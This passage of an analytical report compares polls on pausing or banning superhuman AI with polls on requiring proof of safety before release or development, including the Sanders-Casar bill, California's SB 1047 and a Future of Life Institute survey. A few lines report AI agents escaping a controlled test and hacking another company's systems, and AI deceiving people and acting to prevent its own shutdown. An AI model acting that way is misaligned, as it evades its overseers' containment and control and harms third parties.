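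Most respondents don't appear to think superhuman AI is remote, so they may not support a halt just because the technology seems far off. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. The median respondent to AIMS in 2023 also gave five years for superintelligence. So about half the public would expect a halt to affect AI development fairly soon.

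Industry leaders have added a condition that the polls mostly leave out. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and a month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in similar terms about slowing down. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, in which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill against new AI data centres. YouGov did mention in 2023 that the letter called for a "world-wide" pause. Verasight's question did not mention whether other countries would join, although a halt by America alone could have very different consequences from a halt by everyone.

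### The Sanders-Casar proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Its main provisions would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence broadly. A system counts if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone can easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out a scheme to disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. The first test is much easier to meet than the usual definition of superhuman AI, which requires a system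 to far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Depending on how a regulator read "broad range", the test could cover systems that companies are already building. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to stop other countries from building one.

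The sponsors base their case for the pause partly on AI companies' promises that are in effect proof-first rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to run it safely and the safeguards were missing. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors argue that the companies haven't acted on these promises, so Congress should stop the work first and write the rules afterwards. A company that accepted the original promise could still reject the bill, because the bill assumes that the condition for stopping has already been met.

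The bill's own pause doesn't require proof of safety either. It ends once the regulator has its rules in place. Lenient rules would let development resume, but if the rules required a demonstration of safety that nobody could give, the pause would in practice become a proof-first rule.

Data for Progress released its poll six days after the announcement. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. This cross-party support is notable for a bill from two of the best-known progressives in Congress. It would be more impressive if the question had named them, but Common Dreams doesn't report whether it did. Its account of the poll also doesn't mention prison terms or any drawbacks of the halt.

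Respondents also had to give one answer to two policies, a pause and a ban. If everyone who said yes accepted both, at least 68% supported each. But someone who cared about only one of them could easily have accepted the other along with it, and the result doesn't show how many did. The 68% is best read as support for a package aimed at dangerous AI. Most voters had probably not heard much argument about an outright ban on superintelligence, since Axios described Sanders that month as the first prominent American politician to call for one.

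### Why "too fast" doesn't mean "pause"

Polls about the speed of AI development produce very similar numbers. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% thought AI was moving too fast. These results should not be counted as support for a pause, because people who think something is moving too fast usually want it to slow down rather than stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published nine days after the Data for Progress poll, reported as its main finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

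Saying that AI is developing too fast also doesn't commit anyone to a policy, because it leaves open who should act, what they should do and what people would give up. The concern may not be about powerful AI, either. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, includes interviews with people who took part in a poll the AP ran with the research organisation NORC. A truck driver in Minnesota worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, and a teacher in Utah worried most about children and privacy. A halt on superintelligence would do little to address either concern.

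Support for a pause can exceed the share of people who think AI development is too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought development was too fast, while 69% supported a six-month pause. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents supported the pause without saying that development was too fast. Some of them may have agreed with whatever they read. Others may have found the pace acceptable, or had no opinion about it, but seen a short pause as a precaution with few drawbacks.

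Party differences also suggest that a question about the speed of AI development is a poor guide to which voters support a halt. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans called the pace too fast in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026. In the Data for Progress poll that month, the parties were 9 points apart on the pause and ban, and 63% of Republicans supported it, a larger share than told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The polls used different samples, so this comparison is rough.

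Some pollsters ask instead about a trade-off between speed and care. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. Fox News made a stronger case for speed by tying it to staying ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters still chose a careful approach. These results are closer to support for a proof-first rule than for a pause, because the questions ask people to accept delay for the sake of getting AI right. But "careful" is easy to agree with, and every AI company would describe its own approach that way.

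### Whether support has changed

Support in the table changed little over three and a half years, but opposition rose. YouGov found 13% against a pause in April 2023, and the AI Policy Institute found 16% against preventing superintelligence that September. Verasight also found 16% opposed in 2025, and Data for Progress found 25% in 2026. The undecided shares in the same four polls, in order, were 18%, 21%, 17% and about 7%. Among people who gave an opinion, support was therefore about 84%, 80%, 81% and 73%.

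Differences in who was surveyed and how they were asked could each have produced the drop in undecided answers without anyone changing their mind. The figures therefore can't establish that undecided people have been joining the opposition as the argument becomes more political. Data for Progress sampled likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions on policy than adults in general, and it asked about a permanent ban as well as a pause. A survey that makes "not sure" less prominent will also get fewer undecided answers.

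Opinion may also have changed even though support was 68% both times, because the proposals differed. The 2023 question cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and was about a six-month pause. The 2026 question was about a much harsher proposal and followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. That proposal would plausibly have got less support in 2023, which would mean support has since risen, but no pollster in the table asked about it that year.

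Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast don't settle whether concern has grown since 2023. The share answering "too fast" was 49% in AIMS in 2023, 63% in February 2026 in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's poll in late September. But 19% were uncertain in AIMS and 16% in Pew, while AP-NORC's three answers about the pace account for nearly everyone. Leaving out the undecided, the shares are about 60% in AIMS, 75% in Pew and 65% in AP-NORC. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) also reports a survey from the same month as AP-NORC's in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The gap between those two polls, taken a few weeks apart, is about as large as the apparent rise since 2023.

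An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from its growth, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results describe general attitudes to AI more than views on a halt. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. Blocking them would slow AI development, but people can object to a data centre over land or electricity without wanting a pause on AI. The most direct test of a trend would be for YouGov to repeat its April 2023 question word for word.

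## Polls on requiring proof of safety first

Polls usually find more support for requiring companies to show that AI is safe than for a pause, and most national results for such a requirement are between 79% and 89%. But nearly all of these questions are about releasing an AI system, so a company could obey most of the rules they describe and keep building more powerful AI.

Pollsters have asked about four requirements, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

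1. testing a system before release;
2. government approval before release, or a government power to block it;
3. proof that a system is safe before release;
4. proof that people can control a system before anyone builds it.

Only a requirement to prove safety before building a system would clearly stop the same work as a pause. Under the other requirements, a company could train a superhuman system and use it privately for its own research. A strict release rule would still discourage some development, because a company has less reason to spend billions of dollars on a system it expects never to sell.

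### Testing and independent review

Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about several possible AI regulations in June 2026 (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Of those surveyed, 89% support requiring an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share support making companies publish their safety test results. Neither rule sets a consequence for a system that does badly, so a company could publish an alarming result and release the system anyway.

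The other 11% opposed each rule, so nobody was counted as undecided. But many people in the same survey chose "not sure" when they had that option. Asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. So the 89% probably includes a fair number of people with no firm view on testing.

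Support stays high when a question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. They support the standards even if these slow the technology down, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A slower pace is a fairly mild drawback, though, and people who already think AI is moving too fast may see it as a benefit.

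A law requiring proof of safety first would need someone to judge that proof, and Americans agree much less about who that should be than about the need for rules. Gallup found that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 72% said independent experts should conduct the safety tests. Only 54% said the US government should write the rules for companies, and 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules.

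### Government approval before release

The most careful test of support for an approval rule comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs people on a policy before asking their opinion. In February 2024 it asked 3,610 registered voters about a proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an independent body would test each new program for bias, security and compliance with the law, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use" (Program for Public Consultation, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* questionnaire, 2024).

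Respondents read five arguments on each side. Between 81% and 87% found each argument for the proposal convincing, and between 49% and 66% found each argument against it convincing. The strongest objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. After reading the arguments, 81% favoured the proposal and 19% opposed it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports support from 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans.

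That is good evidence that support for an approval rule can survive counterarguments, but some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 71% rated the proposal above 5. So at least 10% of the sample favoured a proposal they rated as just tolerable or worse. In another result from the University of Maryland, 79% supported a government test, and majorities of 59% to 69% found the opposing arguments convincing.

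The proposal covers software for tasks like screening loan applications and contains very little about superhuman AI. A company can plausibly show that software for these tasks follows the law and treats applicants fairly, so voters who accepted this rule accepted a test that many products would pass.

A later poll asked about the most advanced systems. In spring 2026, the White House was considering a formal review of new AI models before release. On 7 May, YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank focused on marriage and family life. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the proposal, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral.

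When the institute presented the review as a White House policy, the usual party gap reversed, with 90% of Donald Trump voters and 79% of Kamala Harris voters in support. The two groups supported safety evaluations equally when the question didn't mention the White House. Some Trump voters were therefore probably backing the president as well as the policy, and some Harris voters probably held back because of him.

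The same poll shows that people can include many kinds of harm under "safety". Voters wanted evaluations for effects on children and families (87%) almost as often as for national security (88%), and majorities wanted them for each of 11 listed harms. The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked about much narrower government tests, focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Two people who both want AI companies to show that a model is safe can therefore have very different harms in mind, such as damage to teenagers' mental health and human extinction.

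Verasight's June 2026 survey also asked whether the federal government should have the authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Support was 80%, 9 points lower than for independent review in the same survey. The power to block goes further than review, but it still leaves the burden of proof with the government. The company can release the system unless somebody finds a risk, whereas a true proof-first rule would make it wait until it had shown the system was safe.

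### Six polls on one California bill

Support for California's Senate Bill 1047 varied widely with the wording of the poll question. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, assess the risk of catastrophic harm before release and take reasonable care to prevent it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

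David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support for SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, paid for that poll. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support. The institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* found 65%. The institute then wrote another poll with Dean Ball, the critic of the Statement on Superintelligence, who was also sceptical of regulating AI, and reported it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

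The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, paid for the poll in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor of the bill, paid for a national YouGov poll and announced it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

| Month in 2024 | Source | Sample | Whose case the question gave | Support / oppose |
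|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | Supporters' | 77% / unknown |
| July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 Californians | Both sides' | 59% / 20% |
| August | AI Policy Institute | Californians | Unknown | 65% / 25% |
| August | Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely voters | Opponents' | 28% / 46% |
| September | AI Policy Institute and Ball | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides' | 62% / 25% |
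| September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 US voters | Supporters' | 80% wanted Newsom to sign / unknown |

David Binder Research described AI that could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, then said the bill would require companies to add "reasonable safeguards". It gave no reason to oppose the bill. The AI Policy Institute also mentioned weapons in its July question, but added that opponents expected "needless" red tape, harm to innovation and companies leaving California.

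The July survey helps explain the 18-point gap between the two polls. Respondents also answered questions about single provisions of the bill without reading opposing arguments, and 67% supported requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic capabilities. That was 8 points higher than the share who supported the whole bill after reading both sides. The opposing arguments, or the bill's other provisions, could therefore account for nearly half of the gap. Undecided respondents may account for much of the rest. In July, 22% weren't sure, and 75% of those who gave an opinion supported the bill, close to David Binder Research's figure.

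Support in July was also fairly tentative. Although 59% had just said they supported the bill, only 47% wanted their own representatives to vote for it, and 38% weren't sure. But just 14% thought the bill regulated AI too aggressively, while 25% thought it didn't go far enough. The doubts seem to have come more from unfamiliarity than from hostility to the idea.

The Chamber of Commerce's poll barely measured support for safety testing. It described a new agency, orders from "state bureaucrats" and fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies", without mentioning tests or catastrophic harm. Few small startups could afford to train a model covered by the bill. Respondents had also just read that AI might bring California up to 11 million jobs within five years. The 28% is mainly a warning that support for a law can depend on whether its supporters or its opponents describe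 it.

The September figure of 62% is the most trustworthy of the six because Ball was involved. The question included his side's best argument, that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and support was still more than twice as high as opposition.

### Proof before release in Britain

Some of the highest support for requiring proof of safety comes from Britain. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

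Milder rules got less support in the same poll. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the UK's AI Safety Institute, and 71% supported a licensing regime. If people had judged the rules by how much they would restrict companies, requiring proof should have had the least support of the three. A government might well enforce a proof requirement through licences. Licensing most likely got 16 points less support than proof because the word sounds like paperwork, while "prove their systems are safe" describes a goal that everyone shares.

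Perrigo says the 87% figure is about a law on release, while ControlAI says it is about a "safety regime for AI development". The difference matters because a rule that applied throughout development, unlike a release rule, could stop a company from building a system. If the question didn't make clear which kind was meant, respondents may have had either in mind.

Other evidence from abroad is more limited. MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* reports a similar level of British support for mandatory testing before release. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), 69% of Australian respondents chose strict rules over minimal ones when those were the only options, but a balanced approach was the most popular answer when it was offered. "Strict rules" need not include proof of safety, so the Australian result is only loosely relevant.

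### Why comparisons with drug approval may raise support

Supporters of rules requiring proof of safety first often compare them to drug approval. The Program for Public Consultation told respondents that tests for AI would be similar to those for drugs. The Institute for Family Studies reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said AI systems should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

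Comparing AI to a new drug probably makes a proof requirement sound easier to meet than it is. People know best the drugs that passed, because pharmacies sell them, and rarely hear about the candidates that failed. The phrase "like a new drug" therefore suggests a test that takes some time and that a good product eventually passes.

It also means respondents don't have to imagine a new institution, since most people already have some idea of who approves medicines and what happens to those that fail.

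A compound that fails drug approval can stay in the laboratory, but an AI system may be dangerous before release. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test in summer 2026 and hacked into another company's systems. A rule modelled on drug approval would not have addressed this unless it also covered testing inside the company.

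None of these polls randomly varied whether the question compared AI to drugs, so the comparison's effect on support is unknown. The Program for Public Consultation did test arguments for and against the comparison. 86% of respondents found it convincing that the government should treat AI like drugs and chemicals, and 51% found it convincing that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs" and that caution would hurt innovation. At least 37% must have found both arguments convincing. In a Verasight question that didn't mention drugs, 89% supported independent review, so the comparison can explain only part of the high support for proof-first rules.

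### Proof before building

High support for release rules doesn't show that people want companies to stop building superhuman AI until they can prove they can control it. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". But the question behind his organisation's 87%, as Perrigo describes it, didn't cover halting development until then.

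In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which asked about building superhuman AI, 64% of American adults thought developers should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This is well below the national results for testing and approval, even though it includes people who would reject superhuman AI even with such proof. One result isn't enough to establish how popular such a rule is, and an agree/disagree question would probably get more support. Still, the result gives reason not to treat 80% or 90% support for testing as support for a halt.

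### The range beside support for a pause

The table below leaves out the Chamber of Commerce's poll, because its question didn't describe a safety requirement.

| Policy | Would it directly stop companies building superhuman AI? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review or safety standards (US) | No | 86–89% |
| Safety testing under SB 1047 | No | 59–80% |
| Government approval or power to block (US) | No | 79–82% |
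| Proof of safety before release (UK) | Not clearly | 87% |
| Proof before building superhuman AI, or never building it (US) | Yes | 64% |
| Explicit pause or prohibition (mostly US) | Yes, if it covers such systems | 63–69% |

Pause questions have also produced lower figures, such as Rethink Priorities' 51% in 2023. In Britain, 60% supported a treaty against smarter-than-human AI in 2023, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), and 60% supported outlawing its development in the 2025 poll. Quinnipiac got a far lower figure in September 2026 by also offering a slowdown as an option. El Balad reports that 30% wanted to pause powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, while 47% wanted to slow development for the same purpose.

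Sampling error can explain only small gaps between such polls. If one pollster interviews 1,000 people and another interviews 2,000, their margins of error with an even split are about 3.1 and 2.2 points. The margin on the difference between the polls is √(3.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.8 points, which is less than the sum of the two because chance errors in separate polls partly cancel out. Chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points, but almost certainly not one of 10.

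The same calculation for the first two polls on SB 1047, which reported margins of 3.5 and 5.2 points, gives a combined margin of about 6.3 points, but their results differed by 18. The results from David Binder Research and the Chamber of Commerce's pollster differed by 49 points, about ten times their combined margin. Larger samples would have made each result more precise, but the questions would still have differed. Differences in scope are just as serious, because a margin of error doesn't account for the risk of using an answer about loan software as evidence about superintelligence.

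The gap is smaller when the questions are more alike. In a 2025 Verasight survey, 81% of people who gave an opinion favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. In Verasight's 2026 survey, in which everyone took a side, 80% supported a federal power to block a risky system, and 89% supported an independent review that systems would not have to pass. The pause was about as popular as the power to block and 8 points less popular than the review. The surveys were about a year apart, so part of that 8-point difference could reflect a change in opinion.

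## Surveys that asked the same people both questions

In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55% of Americans favoured having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. That April, Elsey and Moss asked an online sample a very similar question for Rethink Priorities and estimated support at 70% (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). Because these polls differed by 15 points on almost the same question, a gap of that size between one pollster's result on requiring proof of safety and another's on a pause may have little to do with the policies.

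When a survey asks the same people both questions, differences in date, panel or weighting can't explain a gap between the answers. The order of the questions can still affect the answers, and the questions may differ in more than one respect. For example, one might cover the release of AI products while the other covers research, or only one might offer a neutral answer.

### What respondents read in the Future of Life Institute's survey

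The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI was defined as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing patients and drafting contracts. The definition of superhuman AI was close to the usual one. Respondents also read which companies were trying to build each kind, that people disagreed about whether anyone should, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

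Respondents then rated seven benefits of expert-level AI as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. Curing diseases was the highest-rated benefit, with 83% calling it a good reason to go ahead, while no risk was rated a good reason not to by more than 64%. For superhuman AI, they rated six of each, and the ratings were much closer: 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to.

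This introduction is much fairer than YouGov's in April 2023, which mentioned only supporters of a pause. But respondents had just rated a list of risks that included extinction, so they had thought about the subject more than most voters ever do. The results show what Americans think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they think without one.

### Two figures of 64%

Two differently designed questions in the survey each produced a figure of 64%. In one, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, from strong support to strong opposition. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe. This wording is a hybrid because it combines a pause with a proof condition.

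The other 64% is a sum. Respondents gave a single view on how superhuman AI should be developed, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two answers behind the total: 30% said never, and 34% said only after someone has confirmed that people can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette describes everyone who gave either answer as "not bought in" to development under current conditions. The same question about expert-level AI gave a smaller total:

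| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| **Sum of these two ("not bought in")** | **57%** | **64%** |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The proof-first answer on its own fell well short of a majority for either kind of AI. Nearly half of the 64% in this survey said "never". These people would presumably also object to building superhuman AI before anyone has shown it is safe, so it is reasonable to count them as supporting at least that requirement. But an ordinary proof-first question doesn't offer "never" as an answer, so most of them would have to say yes to it, and the pollster would record them as supporting a condition when they want a permanent ban.

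Both figures are 64%, but that doesn't show the two framings are equally popular, because the survey had no question about a pause without a proof condition. The result does suggest that people will accept the words "immediate pause" when the pause has a clear purpose and a way to end. The two groups of 64% may also be only partly the same people. Based on the totals alone, as little as 28% of the sample could be in both (64 + 64 − 100).

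The pause also covered "advanced AI", a term Bryson Gillette uses for both expert-level and superhuman systems, so the 57% for expert-level AI is arguably the better comparison. At least 7% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is safe but did not choose "never" or "only once safe" for expert-level AI. Some may have been thinking only of superhuman AI. Others may have supported the pause because people agree more easily when they rate one proposal at a time, and 7 points is about what one would expect from this tendency to agree.

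### Slow development was more popular than a pause

Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, 9 points more than the pause. About as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment.

Because the same people rated both approaches, the margin of error on the 9-point difference depends on how many accepted only one. The margin is about 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n), where a is the share who accepted only slow development, b is the share who accepted only the pause, and n is the number of respondents. If everyone who accepted the pause also accepted slow development, a is 9%, b is zero, and the margin is about 1.3 points. If the two groups overlapped as little as the totals allow, a is 36%, b is 27%, and the margin is about 3.5 points. Weighting would widen both margins a little, but chance is a poor explanation for a 9-point gap.

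At least 37% of adults supported both the pause and slow development. They could have meant a pause now and slow development afterwards, which is a coherent position. The popularity of a fourth approach, regulating AI like software, is harder to explain, because governments rarely make anyone prove that ordinary software is safe before selling it. At least 64% must have supported this approach, since it ranked third overall, ahead of the pause. Support for the four approaches adds up to at least 274%, so the average respondent supported at least 2.7 of them.

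The 64% who supported a pause therefore found it acceptable, but many of them may have preferred something milder. Only a forced choice can show whether they did. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) put policy choices to 1,007 likely voters in a June 2026 survey, reported in *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

### How the results changed in summaries

The Future of Life Institute's list of highlights correctly describes the 64% total for superhuman AI as people who want to wait for proof or never build it. The press release that Hardin wrote for the institute omits "never" and reports that 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 34% chose an answer with a safety condition, and in Bryson Gillette's wording, that answer required confirmation but didn't mention agreement among scientists. The press release's wording about scientists is closer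 to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute released with the poll.

Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) simplified the other 64% result in the opposite way. It reported that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development and did not mention the safety condition. Someone who read only the press release and Axios would have thought that the survey found 64% support for requiring proof of safety first and, separately, 64% support for a pause, when it had not measured either one on its own.

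Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure covers everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible". It therefore includes the roughly 11% who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes, as well as the people Bryson Gillette called ambiguous. None of these people said they opposed a race, though some may well oppose one.

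The institute also says that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Yet when respondents rated "unrestricted development" by itself, 39% of those who knew least about AI supported it. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone represent nearly 6% of all adults. Support was 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. The 5% is a fair count of those who chose the fastest option from a list, but far more people accept unrestricted development when asked about it separately. The rating question made it easy to support a pause too.

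### Who favours a pause

The pause was not among the three most popular approaches for Democrats, Republicans or independents. It came third among women and among people without a college degree. It came second among people in households earning under $50,000 a year and among people who had never used AI tools or had used them only once or twice. The most popular approach among men was regulating AI like software.

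Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do, and sorted them by how many of 16 answers they got right. The pause came second among the lowest scorers and didn't reach the top three among the highest. But the highest scorers were the most opposed to development under current conditions:

| Score on AI capabilities | Share of sample | "Not bought in": expert-level AI | "Not bought in": superhuman AI | Was the pause a top-three approach? |
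|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 71% | 72% | No |
| Moderate | 61% | 58% | 64% | No |
| Low | 15% | 45% | 49% | Yes, second |

The two framings may therefore appeal to somewhat different people. People who know more about AI may want proof of safety but expect a testing regime to provide it, while those who know little may find a pause easier to picture than a regulator. But the rankings don't show how much support a pause had in each group. If low scorers were less keen on every approach, the pause could rank second among them, higher than it did among high scorers, and still have fewer supporters.

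The link between knowledge and caution is also somewhat doubtful. The test's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which fewer than half of respondents recognised. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to know these things, so the test partly measured exposure to those warnings. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were over-represented among those happy for development to continue, while people who claimed little or none were over-represented among those who weren't.

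### The Rethink Priorities survey

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, three weeks after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes" before they started, so they can't have joined because of an interest in AI. Elsey and Moss estimated how opinion varied with traits such as age, education, party and state, and used the population's known make-up to calculate national figures.

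They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000, and added a short statement of the opposing view from other technology leaders. Of the respondents, 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. In the same survey, 70% said a federal agency should regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, 21% said it shouldn't, and 9% didn't know.

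Support differed by 19 points, but opposition by only 4. The pause question offered a neutral answer, while the regulation question asked for yes or no. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause and 77% supported regulation, a gap of about 10 points. This calculation assumes that neutral people would have split like everyone else, and they might have leaned against the pause. Still, a good part of the 19-point gap probably comes from the answer options.

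Elsey and Moss suggest that support for a pause may have been lower in their survey than in YouGov's polls because their framing was more neutral. But one of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% of respondents still supported a pause. Hearing that some leaders disagree therefore can't explain much of the difference by itself.

The regulation question also only loosely measures support for requiring proof of safety first. Respondents had to infer that regulation like the FDA's would make a company show that its product is safe before selling it. Someone could just as easily have said yes because they wanted inspections, or because they generally felt that somebody should be in charge.

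Democrats favoured a federal agency more than Republicans and independents did, while support for a pause didn't vary by party. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people imagined laboratories pausing voluntarily, without government involvement, or had doubts about FDA-style regulation. If so, the safety requirement's advantage over the pause depends partly on trust in government and should be smaller among Republicans. A pollster could test this by asking about a government-enforced pause and a safety test run by an independent body.

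People who worried more about AI, or thought it more likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, were also more likely to support a pause. These links were weaker and less reliable for regulation. Wanting a regulator seems to be a fairly ordinary view that doesn't require much alarm about AI.

Some 72% of respondents worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, and 48% expected it to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm. Elsey and Moss warn that the subject was probably new to most respondents, and that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" from people with no real attitude. The warning applies to both results, but more to the pause, which had been in the news for only a few weeks, while the FDA was already familiar. They called their results preliminary and had already begun a qualitative study of how people think about these questions.

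### Gaps in other surveys

At least three other surveys asked one sample about both kinds of policy. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute about a requirement to show that advanced models are safe before release and about a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. The institute announced the results in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*. In March 2023, the British polling company Public First asked 2,052 people whether several policies were good or bad ideas. The policies included a ban on new AI research and a new agency like the FDA, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024).

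The Future of Life Institute polled on the subject again in February 2026, asking 1,004 likely voters whether they agreed with a long list of statements (*AI Principles*, 2026). One statement, in almost the same words as the Statement on Superintelligence, would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Another would require a review of highly autonomous systems before development, with independent oversight.

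| Survey | Safety rule or regulator | For / against | Pause or prohibition | For / against | Gap in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Public First (AI Impacts) | Agency like the FDA | 50% / 23% | Ban on new AI research | 24% / 48% | 26 points |
| April 2023 (Elsey and Moss) | Regulation like the FDA's | 70% / 21% | Pause on some AI research | 51% / 25% | 19 points |
| July 2023 (AIPI) | Show safety before release | 65% / 11% | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% / 25% | 16 points |
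| February 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Review before development | 77% / 3% | Prohibition until consensus on safety | 69% / 9% | 8 points |

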